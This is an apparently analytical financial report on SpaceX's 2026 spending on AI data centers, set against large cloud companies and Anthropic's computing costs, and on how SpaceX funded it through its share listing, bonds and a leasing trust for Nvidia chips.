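Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the October earnings call that the company was installing one AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, as 鲍 reports. An accelerator is a chip for AI calculations, either a GPU or one of Amazon's own Trainium chips. At that rate, Amazon installs about 185,000 a month, 3.7 times the roughly 50,000 a month that SpaceX installed in the third quarter by the estimate in the third section. The ratio is almost the same as in dollars. The match is partly luck, because SpaceX's rate could be anywhere from 33,000 to 67,000 a month, and a Trainium chip costs less and does less than one of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Still,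 it suggests that the gap in capex reflects a real gap in equipment.

Musk expects SpaceX to put 220,000 chips a month into service, which would be more than Amazon installs now.

### Growth over a year and over a quarter

SpaceX's capex rose to 2.8 times its level of a year earlier, the largest multiple of the five. Alphabet's more than doubled, from about $24 billion. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capex nearly doubled.

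Amazon's year-over-year increase for the third quarter has to be estimated from figures for longer periods. Over the 12 months to September 2026, its operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, which implies capex of $210.7 billion. It spent $172.2 billion of that in the first three quarters of 2026, by Tunguz's figures for the first two and 鲍's for the third, which leaves $38.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Amazon spent $128 billion in all of 2025, including $24.3 billion in the first quarter, so it spent about $65 billion in the second and third quarters together. If spending rose every quarter that year, Amazon spent between $33 billion and $38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and 2.0 to 2.3 times as much in the third quarter of 2026.

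Microsoft's capex grew 30%, the least of the five, but its cash payments for property and equipment rose 103%, according to Freedom Bunker. Microsoft said the figures differ because it pays for some equipment after it arrives and because finance leases made up a smaller share of its capex than before. On a cash basis, Microsoft's growth was close to that of Amazon and Alphabet.

SpaceX ranks first by either measure, but its spending started from a much lower level. Its capex rose by $12.7 billion over the year, while Alphabet's rose by about $27 billion.

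Between the second and third quarters of 2026, however, SpaceX's capex rose by 7%, the smallest increase of the five. Amazon's rose by 43%, Alphabet's by 14%, Meta's by 12% and Microsoft's by 10%.

SpaceX's capex will probably grow the fastest again in the fourth quarter, when the company expects it to roughly double. If Amazon keeps to its forecast for the year, it will spend about $48 billion, a third less than in the third quarter. SpaceX would then spend at least about three-quarters as much as Amazon, up from a quarter as much three months earlier. Meta's forecast implies fourth-quarter spending of $49 billion to $59 billion, and Alphabet's implies $63 billion to $73 billion. As with SpaceX's own growth rates, a single quarter is a poor basis for ranking the companies. Amazon's dip is unlikely to last, because it expects a significant increase in 2027, as does Alphabet.

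### The burden on revenue and cash

SpaceX spent $1.34 on capex for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while the other four companies spent between 38 and 54 cents. SpaceX's figure fell from $2.35 in the second quarter, mainly because its revenue nearly doubled.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SpaceX, because the others have enormous older businesses whose revenue makes their capex look small. Amazon takes in more than $150 billion a quarter outside its cloud division, much of it from selling goods at low margins. Setting capex against cloud revenue alone gives a different picture:

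| Company | Revenue compared | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Capex as share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (AI capex only) | AI segment | $7.6 billion | 218% |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 167% |
| Amazon | AWS | $46.0 billion | 165% |
| Microsoft | Azure | $33.2 billion | 136% |

These percentages are too high for the three larger companies, because some of their capex goes to Google's search engine, Microsoft's office software or Amazon's warehouses. SpaceX still has the highest ratio, but it is no longer far ahead of the others. All four companies are spending more on new capacity than their cloud or AI businesses bring in.

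The larger companies differ from SpaceX mainly in how much cash their other businesses generate. Dividing operating cash flow by capex shows what share of its capex a company could pay for from operations. SpaceX had a free cash outflow of $10.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, so its operations must have brought in about $9.6 billion, just under half of its capex.

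CoreWeave and Oracle, which both rent out computing capacity, are useful comparisons. CoreWeave is a neocloud with no other large business. Oracle long sold mainly database software and now builds data centers for AI developers. Tunguz calculated both companies' ratios for earlier quarters.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow as share of capex |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | 147% |
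| Meta | July to September 2026 | 94% |
| Oracle | March to May 2026 | 89% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | 82% |
| Amazon | October 2025 to September 2026 | 80% |
| SpaceX | July to September 2026 | about 49% |
| CoreWeave | January to March 2026 | 39% |

Microsoft's ratio uses its cash payments and leaves out new finance leases. With the leases, it would be 128%, still the only one above 100%.

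SpaceX's position has improved quickly. By Tunguz's calculation, its operations paid for only 12% of its capex in the first half of 2026, a far smaller share than CoreWeave's. The larger companies' ratios fell between the second and third quarters, Microsoft's from 155% to 147%, Alphabet's from 87% to 82%, and Meta's from just over 100% to 94%. Tunguz's figures for SpaceX and CoreWeave are too favorable because they leave out equipment the companies had not yet paid for or had bought with separate financing. Including it would lower CoreWeave's ratio to 24%.

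SpaceX's shortfall was $10.0 billion, slightly larger than Alphabet's $9.1 billion, although Alphabet's capex was 2.6 times as high. Meta's shortfall was $2.1 billion. SpaceX has had to cover its shortfall with money raised from investors and lenders, whereas Meta still had $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September.

Investors watched cash flow closely in October. Alphabet's shares fell by 8% to 9% in after-hours trading when it reported negative free cash flow, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Microsoft's shares rose by 2.6% after it reported $18.6 billion of free cash flow, about $10 billion more than analysts expected. Part of the difference arose because the late deliveries postponed some of Microsoft's spending.

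Oracle has promised the most restraint. It said in late October that its capital spending would peak in its current fiscal year and the next, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, according to CNA. Like SpaceX, Oracle is building capacity for other companies to use, but it plans to level off its spending while SpaceX's is still accelerating.

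### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing

Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public, and added its third-quarter results in early November. Its computing and infrastructure costs were about $10 billion in the quarter, on revenue of about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Those costs were equal to 58% or 59% of revenue.

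These costs are growing faster than SpaceX's capex. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that they rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which means they went from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves roughly $2.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much.

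SpaceX received a large part of that money. Anthropic's full fee for three months is $3.75 billion, equal to 38% of its computing costs in the quarter.

Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. In the third quarter its customers wanted more than it had reserved, so it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). SpaceX may well have been the main supplier. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease, and its $3.75 billion fee would fit within the $5 billion. If SpaceX was the main supplier, the rents behind its claim of fast payback are high partly because Anthropic needed capacity quickly, and they could fall once the capacity Anthropic reserved earlier becomes available.

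*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also links the short-term capacity to Anthropic's return to a loss, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. A $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program was large enough to account for the whole loss. Revenue growth also slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters, then 47% between the second and third.

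Anthropic, which rents computing capacity, has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, under agreements that run as far as 2045. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
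| Broadcom (leases of equipment) | about $161 billion |
| Google | about $121 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | about $110 billion |

The total leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those deals do not set a fixed amount.

Anthropic would pay SpaceX $120.5 billion if it stayed to the end of the contract, which is more than the $84.5 billion in earlier reports. It is also nearly twice SpaceX's $63 billion backlog for all its customers, probably because the backlog leaves out payments that a customer can avoid by cancelling.

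Alphabet's commitments are even larger, at $1.08 trillion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. But that is only about twice its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, while Anthropic's commitments are 13 times its annual revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also notes that Anthropic is bound by its commitments while its customers can leave at any time.

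SpaceX is exposed in a similar way, since it pays for its chips up front and its customers can leave at short notice. If demand fell, SpaceX could stop ordering more equipment and rent what it had to someone else or use it for Grok, while a company renting computing capacity on long contracts would still owe rent. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX appears to be the most flexible of its large supplier contracts, so it would be an obvious one to drop first.

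OpenAI's costs are harder to compare. Its filing for a share offering is confidential, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the offering will not take place in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's commitments appear indirectly in its suppliers' accounts. Microsoft had a $677 billion backlog at the end of September, and Freedom Bunker traces much of investors' interest in that figure to a giant commitment OpenAI made to Azure in the fall of 2025. AWS, which serves both OpenAI and Anthropic, had a $578 billion backlog. SpaceX's backlog is about a tenth of either.

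### Whether more spending produces better models

The companies that spend most on data centers do not have the best models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, ranks them by its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with a score of 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

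Grok's position has probably slipped since the summer. Tunguz reports that Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the index in August with 54 points, six behind the leader. Two of the three models above it were Anthropic's, so SpaceX ranked third among developers. Grok 4.5 was further behind in programming, solving 64.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. By late October Amazon was offering a newer version, Grok 4.7. Three other developers took the first three places in November, so SpaceX could have been fourth at best.

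| Developer | Spending, Q3 2026 | Standing on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $10 billion (computing costs) | first in November |
| OpenAI | not public | second in November |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion (capex) | third in November |
| SpaceX | $19.6 billion (capex) | fourth in August, fourth at best in November |
| Meta | $34.9 billion (capex) | 21 points behind the leader in November |

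Meta's place is based on Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model and which scored 44. This score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest and third-largest spenders, had no model in the top three. Both sell access to other developers' models, and Amazon's include Claude, GPT and Grok.

Research spending is a better measure than capex of what developers spend on making their models, because so much of the equipment serves customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, two-thirds of its total computing costs. SpaceX's AI segment spent about $4.6 billion on research and development in the same six months, including salaries. By this measure Anthropic, which has the better models, also spent more on making them, even though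 SpaceX's AI capex over the same period was $23.6 billion.

Two companies are too few to establish a rule, and cause and effect may run in both directions, since Anthropic's revenue pays for its research and it earns that revenue because its models are good. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar of computing costs, up from 40 cents in early 2025. That fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when it was paying for expensive short-term capacity.

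There is also a delay between buying chips and releasing a model trained on them. Grok 4.5 came out in July, so anything SpaceX bought in the third quarter could benefit only later models.

Training a leading model may need less computing than these budgets suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. He attributed most of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms.

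SpaceX could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two weeks with a tenth of its September capacity, or roughly 85,000 chips. This assumes that each of its newer chips performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second during training, a plausible round figure. Renting the 85,000 chips for two weeks at the price Google pays would cost about $320 million, or 2% of SpaceX's AI capex in the third quarter.

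A final training run is only a small part of the cost of a model, though. Developers first run many experiments to find better algorithms and other methods that work, and most of these experiments fail. A developer with more chips can run them faster. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, SpaceX owns more than enough computers to build a leading model, and Grok's progress depends more on how many of them SpaceX keeps for research and how well it uses them than on how many it buys.

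## How SpaceX paid for the spending up to September 2026

SpaceX paid for most of its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 with money from new shareholders. It spent $48.1 billion, while its operations brought in about $13.1 billion of cash. To cover the $35 billion gap and build up a reserve, it raised about $99 billion from investors and lenders, net of debt repayments and share buybacks. Nine-tenths of that came from selling shares.

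### Cash in and cash out

The first-half totals below come from SpaceX's August results. The first-quarter figures for loans and share sales come from Weiss Ratings, which publishes data on listed companies. The third-quarter figures combine SpaceX's free cash flow, as reported by Hargreaves Lansdown, with its reserves, as reported by Teslarati. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
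|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the start | 24.7 | 100.0 | 24.7 |
| Operating cash flow | 3.5 | about 9.6 | about 13.1 |
| Capital expenditure | −28.5 | −19.6 | −48.1 |
| Free cash flow | −25.0 | −10.0 | −35.0 |
| Shares sold | 94.1 | – | 94.1 |
| Shares bought back | −4.4 | – | −4.4 |
| Debt raised | 47.7 | – | 47.7 |
| Debt repaid | −38.4 | – | −38.4 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | about 0 | about 1.3 |
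| Cash and securities at the end | 100.0 | about 90 | about 90 |

Despite the dashes, SpaceX may have borrowed or repaid money in the third quarter. Its reserves fell by almost exactly its free cash outflow, so any loans, repayments and share sales must have roughly cancelled out. "Everything else" includes them, along with fees, currency changes and smaller loans from the second quarter.

Operating cash flow is what customers pay minus what the company pays for staff, electricity, interest, tax and other running costs. It was positive even though SpaceX made a net loss of $0.4 billion over the nine months, because depreciation and share-based pay add to the loss without using cash. ABC Color's *SpaceX perdió 1.084 millones de dólares en los nueve primeros meses* (2026) gives a larger loss of $1.1 billion because it counts the loss attributable to shareholders. In the first half, that loss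 was $0.7 billion higher than the net loss.

SpaceX's free cash outflow peaked in the second quarter at about $16 billion, a figure implied by the $9.1 billion that StatMuse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Class A Common Stock* lists for the first. The outflow narrowed to $10.0 billion in the third quarter, even though capex rose again. Analysts had expected $8.0 billion.

SpaceX sold $8.4 billion of shares in the first quarter, months before its public listing. Because the accounts are recast, this includes any shares xAI sold in January, before the merger. The buybacks happened in the same quarter. Private companies often buy back shares so that employees can turn them into cash, and SpaceX may have done so for the same reason.

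SpaceX borrowed and repaid so much because it refinanced much of the same debt twice within four months. It borrowed only $9.3 billion more than it repaid.

### How much Starlink contributes

Connectivity, the segment that includes Starlink, earns most of SpaceX's profit, but its operating income of $2.37 billion in the third quarter was only 14% of the $16.4 billion of AI capex. Yet press accounts often say that Starlink funds the AI build-out. The Next Web called it "the cash machine funding everything else" in August, and KSL described the segment in October as the company's main financial engine.

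Subtracting each segment's capex from its adjusted EBITDA shows roughly which segments had cash to spare in the first half of 2026, though it leaves out interest, tax and the timing of payments. Operating income is less suitable because it is lower than the cash Starlink brings in and leaves out what Starlink spends on its own satellites.

| Segment | Adjusted EBITDA | Capex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
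| Connectivity | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Space | −$0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| AI | $0.5 billion | $23.6 billion | −$23.0 billion |
| Whole company | $4.7 billion | $28.5 billion | −$23.8 billion |

Starlink's surplus of $2.0 billion was smaller than the Space segment's deficit, which came mainly from developing Starship, so SpaceX's two older businesses together had no surplus to put toward AI. Even Starlink's whole surplus would have covered just 8% of AI capex.

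The Connectivity and Space segments did a little better in the third quarter. If depreciation and share-based pay stayed near their second-quarter levels, Connectivity had adjusted EBITDA of about $3.3 billion. Its capex was about $1.7 billion if it took the same share of non-AI spending as in the first half. That leaves a surplus of about $1.6 billion, a tenth of AI capex. After subtracting the Space segment's deficit, the surplus was perhaps $0.5 billion.

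The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA was about $5 billion in the same quarter, enough to pay for 30% of its capex. Companies that rent SpaceX's computers therefore now contribute more to the build-out than Starlink's subscribers do.

The split between Starlink and the rocket business depends partly on how SpaceX accounts for launches. SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost and adds that cost to their value, as The Primer Desk explains. If Starlink had to pay the market price for launches, its surplus and the Space segment's deficit would shrink by the same amount. The two together would still have no surplus in the first half.

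Starlink may contribute more by helping SpaceX borrow than by paying for chips directly. Its income comes from millions of subscribers rather than a few AI developers that can leave at short notice, which probably makes lenders more willing to lend to SpaceX at moderate rates.

### The debts that came with xAI and X

SpaceX had about $23 billion of debt at the end of 2025, up from $14 billion a year earlier. Pau and Weinberg (2026), reporting for the technology news site The Information, linked the rise to xAI. By merging with it, SpaceX took on loans to both xAI and X and a secured note that charged 12.5% a year. ("Secured" means that the lenders could seize certain assets if the borrower failed to pay.)

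Taking on xAI's debt in the merger immediately put SpaceX in technical default on its revolving credit facility, a standing arrangement that lets a company borrow and repay as it needs. SpaceX had broken a condition of the facility but had not missed a payment. The lenders waived the default on 2 March 2026.

Over the next few days, SpaceX drew a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company can arrange permanent financing. It used the money to repay the 12.5% note and two loans from the X and xAI side. SpaceX recorded a $1,526 million loss on the repayments, including $1,164 million in penalties for repaying early. This was nearly a third of its $4.8 billion loss in the first half.

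The penalties were probably worth paying. SpaceX's interest expense, excluding interest to related parties, was $478 million in the first quarter, when it had the old debt for about two months and the bridge loan for one. It fell to $302 million in the second quarter, when the bridge loan was in place for almost the whole period. On these figures, the old debt cost roughly 12% a year and the bridge loan 6%. Replacing $18.4 billion of old debt would therefore save about $1.1 billion a year, so SpaceX would recover the penalties in about a year.

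SpaceX did not refinance all the inherited debt. xAI had also arranged to lease chips and other AI equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. In such deals, the investment firm usually sets up a separate company that raises money, buys the chips and rents them to the AI developer. The developer gets the chips without paying for them up front, and the investors can take them back if the developer stops paying rent.

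A lease can still count as debt when the developer has committed to pay for most of the equipment's value. Pau and Weinberg report that SpaceX recorded the Valor deal as $4.5 billion of debt. Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, sits on SpaceX's board, so SpaceX has to disclose its deals with Valor as related-party transactions.

SpaceX's balance sheet for December 2025 lists $4.5 billion of debt to related parties, which matches the Valor lease. By the end of June 2026, that debt had tripled to $13.3 billion, about a third of the company's $39.4 billion total. SpaceX does not name the lender in its August results, but most of the increase presumably came from leasing more equipment from Valor.

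This debt is also expensive. SpaceX's interest expense to related parties was $327 million in the second quarter, or $1.3 billion at an annual rate. That is 10% of the June balance, and the true rate was higher if the balance grew during the quarter. The bonds SpaceX sold in June cost less than 6%. Investors may have asked for a high return because xAI was financially weaker than SpaceX when it arranged the lease and because chips lose value quickly.

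The capex figures may leave out some leased equipment. SpaceX's debt rose by about $6.2 billion in the first quarter, to the $29.1 billion given in Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026), but the company borrowed only $4.3 billion more in cash than it repaid. Much of the other $1.9 billion was probably equipment leased with no upfront payment. That is small compared with the quarter's $10.1 billion of capex, but it suggests that SpaceX was adding computers slightly faster than the capex figures imply.

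### What the June listing raised

SpaceX needed new money by the spring. Its cash fell from $24.7 billion at the end of December to $15.9 billion at the end of March, according to StatMuse, and it seems to have had about $6.5 billion in securities at that point. Without the listing and other new financing, the second quarter's outflow of $16 billion would have left it with around $6 billion in cash and securities, and it still had to repay the $20 billion bridge loan.

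The listing brought in $85.7 billion after costs. Most press reports gave $75 billion, which covers only the 555.6 million shares in the basic offer. SpaceX had also given the banks that managed the sale an option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, and they used it in full. In total, SpaceX sold 638.9 million shares at $135 each, for $86.25 billion before costs.

Fees and other costs came to $575 million, or 0.67% of the total. According to The Primer Desk, this is roughly a tenth of the usual percentage for a public offering, because banks accept a much lower rate on a very large sale.

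The new shares made up slightly less than 5% of the company, so existing shareholders gave up only a small part of their stake. The sale raised more than twice SpaceX's AI capex for the first nine months of the year and, unlike with a loan, SpaceX never has to pay the money back.

In August, Johnsen said that the company's financial strength gave it "substantial capacity to invest" in Starship, Starlink satellites and its AI platform, without committing a particular amount to any of them. Most of the listing money SpaceX has spent has gone on data centers, since AI accounted for 83% of capex in the first nine months.

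### The $25 billion of bonds

SpaceX sold its first bonds on 23 June, eleven days after its shares began trading. It raised $25 billion and used $20 billion to repay the bridge loan, so the sale added only about $5 billion to its reserves. The sale mainly replaced short-term debt with bonds that fall due between 2031 and 2056, in 11.7 years on average.

The bonds are investment-grade, meaning rating agencies consider default unlikely. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold few or no bonds below that grade, so the rating gives a company access to far more lenders. Gulf News reports that Johnsen has said SpaceX intends to maintain an "investment-grade balance sheet".

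The amounts and rates below come from The Primer Desk. The prices come from Tunguz (2026) and date from early August, the week of SpaceX's first quarterly report.

| Due in July | Amount | Interest rate | Interest per year | Price per $100 in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | $375 million | $97.67 |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | $339 million | $96.49 |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | $353 million | below $100 |
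| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | $165 million | below $100 |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | $233 million | about $90 |

The interest is $1.46 billion a year, or 5.855% of the total. SpaceX can easily afford that now, since its operating income in the third quarter alone was $2.79 billion.

All five bonds were trading below face value in August. Their prices indicate what new borrowing would have cost SpaceX at the time, though they don't change what it pays on these bonds. Someone who bought the 2056 bond at $90 and held it until it matured would earn about 7.5% a year, compared with the 6.65% SpaceX agreed to pay in June. The return on the 2031 bond had risen from 5.35% to about 5.9%.

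Tunguz takes the larger discounts on the longer bonds as a sign that lenders had more doubts about SpaceX's long-term plans than its near-term ones. But part of the difference arises because a 30-year bond loses more value than a five-year one when the return investors demand rises by the same amount, since its buyer is stuck with the old interest rate for longer. If the return on the 2056 bond had risen only as much as that on the 2031 bond, its price would still have fallen to about $93.40. That accounts for about two-thirds of its discount, and the rest might reflect doubts about SpaceX's distant future. A general rise in interest rates over the summer could also explain part of the fall in the prices of all five bonds.

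### Why reserves fell by only $10 billion

SpaceX had $100.0 billion in reserves at the end of June, with $93.5 billion in cash and $6.5 billion in marketable securities (investments it can sell quickly). At the end of September it had about $90 billion.

SpaceX's cash fell by $42.2 billion over the quarter to $51.3 billion, according to its quarterly report. That drop was more than twice the quarter's capex, but SpaceX had moved about $32 billion of the money into securities, where it was still available to spend.

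SpaceX's total reserves fell by $10 billion in the quarter, about half of its $19.6 billion of capex. It covered most of the rest by earning more, rather than by borrowing, collecting money from customers in advance or delaying payments to suppliers.

New debt funded little of the spending. Hargreaves Lansdown puts SpaceX's net cash, its reserves minus debt and leases, at $51.0 billion at the end of September. (The similarity to the $51.3 billion of cash is a coincidence.) With reserves of about $90 billion, that implies $39 billion of debt and leases, almost the same as in June. Neither the $40 billion chip financing nor the November bond sale had added to that total by the end of September.

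At the end of June, SpaceX had $14.3 billion of deferred revenue, which is customers' payment for services it has yet to provide. This rose by $2.2 billion in the first half of the year, but the amount that other customers owed SpaceX rose by $2.0 billion, so the two increases almost cancelled out.

SpaceX's unpaid supplier bills fell from $11.8 billion to $8.2 billion in the first half, so delaying payments did not help fund its spending either. Late payment for equipment would not explain a gap between capex and the fall in reserves anyway, because SpaceX appears to count equipment as capex when it pays for it. In the first quarter, its reported capex of $10.1 billion matched the cash it paid for property and equipment.

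Customer deposits and unpaid supplier bills could still have contributed some cash in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is normally lower than adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest and tax. It was $1.1 billion lower in the second quarter but about $0.8 billion higher in the third. Part of the change probably came from interest earned on the company's much larger reserves. SpaceX may also not have paid any interest on its new bonds yet, because American companies usually pay it every six months. The rest could be early payments from customers or later payments to suppliers.

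Together, these effects account for about $1.9 billion of the $7.2 billion rise in operating cash flow between the second and third quarters. The other $5.3 billion came from higher adjusted EBITDA. The AI segment supplied $3.9 billion of the EBITDA increase, mainly by renting out more computers.

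## The next round of spending and the borrowing behind it

SpaceX expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, about twice as much as in the third. Its reserves can cover that. For 2027 it has arranged about $44 billion of outside financing, in which investors pay for Nvidia chips and SpaceX rents them for about five years. SpaceX has to pay that rent even if its customers leave.

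### The October forecasts

SpaceX gave the capital spending forecast on its 20 October earnings call. It also said it aims to have 2.5 to 3 GW of computing capacity by the end of the year, up from 1.7 GW in September, and expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending*, 2026). Analysts had expected revenue of $22.2 billion for that quarter, Free Press Journal reports.

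Some early reports gave much lower forecasts for capex. Reuters wrote in its story on the results that SpaceX expected it to stay around $19.6 billion in the near future. That was probably the guidance from August, when Johnsen, the finance chief, said capital spending would be similar for the next two quarters, according to Fortune (2026). The October earnings release had no full-year forecast, as Gerut notes, so reporters had nothing newer until Johnsen spoke on the call. The August guidance was about right for the third quarter, but SpaceX doubled its plan for the fourth within eleven weeks.

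Known contracts account for much of the revenue forecast. Third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion. Anthropic's larger bill of $3.1 billion a month would add about $5.6 billion a quarter, Google's full fee up to $2.8 billion, the six-month contracts signed in July about $3.4 billion, and a full quarter of Cursor $0.6 billion. Together, these would bring quarterly revenue to about $27 billion. The other $6 billion to $10 billion in the forecast would have to come from newer contracts, higher prices or growth at Starlink.

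The forecast also assumes growth continues after December. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that SpaceX expects annualized revenue of $100 billion based on December's sales, or $8.3 billion for the month. The first-quarter forecast averages $11 billion to $12.3 billion a month.

### Ten gigawatts, orbit and a chip factory

On the August call, SpaceX set a target of 10 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2027. It planned 20 GW of power and cooling equipment by then and expected to get at least 15 GW, according to StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By October the computing target had grown to about 13 GW, with about 3 GW at the end of 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027.

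At $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, getting from 3 GW to 10 GW would cost $210 billion to $350 billion. Getting to 13 GW would cost $300 billion to $500 billion, four to six times what SpaceX expects to spend in all of 2026. Finding the land, power and chips may be a bigger obstacle than money. Hargreaves Lansdown calls finding enough of them for 10 GW in a year "a massive ask". Musk's figure of 220,000 chips a month comes to 2.6 million a year, or 5.3 GW at 2 kilowatts each. That would bring the total to a little over 8 GW, unless the new chips draw much more power than the current ones.

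Musk's revenue goals depend on this build-out. He said in October that annual recurring revenue could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to Financial Express. Google pays about $50 a year per watt, so 10 GW fully rented at that price would bring in $500 billion a year. The upper figure would take 20 GW or much higher prices. According to *SpaceX (Trans)* (DolphinResearch, 2026), SpaceX aimed internally for $1 trillion in revenue in 2031 before its listing, and in August it moved the date to 2030. In October Musk wrote that 2028 was "no longer impossible".

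Some of the new capacity may be in Texas. Musk plans a $24 billion gas-powered AI data center at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. At Hargreaves Lansdown's prices per gigawatt, $24 billion would pay for 0.5 to 0.8 GW of capacity. SpaceX has already met resistance to a proposed data center in the state.

SpaceX also wants to put data centers in orbit, where satellites could run on constant sunlight and would need no land. According to Asianet Newsable, Johnsen said in November that the first dedicated satellites, called Starmind, would fly in 2027 and that capacity would reach gigawatt scale in 2029. The first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, so a gigawatt would take more than 8,000 satellites.

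Wood Mackenzie estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion, nearly three times SpaceX's total AI capex since the start of 2023. Johnsen expects orbit to become cheaper than the ground once Starship's second stage can fly repeatedly. SpaceX caught that stage at the launch pad for the first time in November but has not yet shown that it can reuse it routinely, and the chips would cost about the same in either place.

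The cost of Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX plans to build in Texas with Tesla, is even harder to estimate. The rating agency S&P left the factory and the orbital data centers out of its June assessment of SpaceX because it could not yet quantify such plans, according to TNOnline's *SpaceX recebe investment grade na Moody's, S&P e Fitch*. S&P added that the plans might need long-term funding if they went ahead.

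### How the chip financing works

In early October the Financial Times reported that SpaceX was seeking about $40 billion for Nvidia chips, $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt. Some investors had received only a two-page memo, according to Financial Express' *Is SpaceX’s $40 billion Nvidia deal the next big test*. On 24 October SpaceX signed a binding commitment with an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo. By late November, investor demand had raised the total to about $44 billion, according to ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026).

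SpaceX does not borrow the money itself. The deal works in four steps:

1. Saturn Funding Trust, a company set up for this deal, borrows from investors by selling them notes, which are a form of bond. The largest early commitments came from funds connected with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR.
2. The trust passes the money to a second company, which buys Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026). (Tom's Hardware has the trust buying them directly.)
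3. That company leases the chips to SpaceX in batches as Nvidia delivers them in the first half of 2027. Each lease runs for five to five and a quarter years, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*.
4. SpaceX pays rent every quarter, and the trust uses it to repay the investors.

According to *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), each rent payment is 5% of the amount financed for that batch of chips, plus fixed interest on the balance still owed. Twenty quarterly payments repay the amount financed in five years. The notes carry an average interest rate of about 8.2% a year. At that rate on the full $44 billion, SpaceX would pay $3.1 billion in the first quarter and $2.2 billion in the last, including about $9.5 billion in interest over the five years. The payments will build up more gradually than this because the leases start at different times.

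xAI used a similar arrangement before SpaceX bought it. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan to borrow up to $12.5 billion for chips at Colossus II in this way, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk’s xAI to raise $20 billion using special Nvidia-backed structure*.

The new deal keeps the trust's notes off SpaceX's balance sheet, but a representative of the rating agency KBRA told CNBC that SpaceX will have to recognize the related liabilities once the leases begin. The effect on reported capex may last longer. Because SpaceX is leasing, much of the $47.3 billion of chips in the deal may never appear in its capex, which could then understate how fast it is building in 2027.

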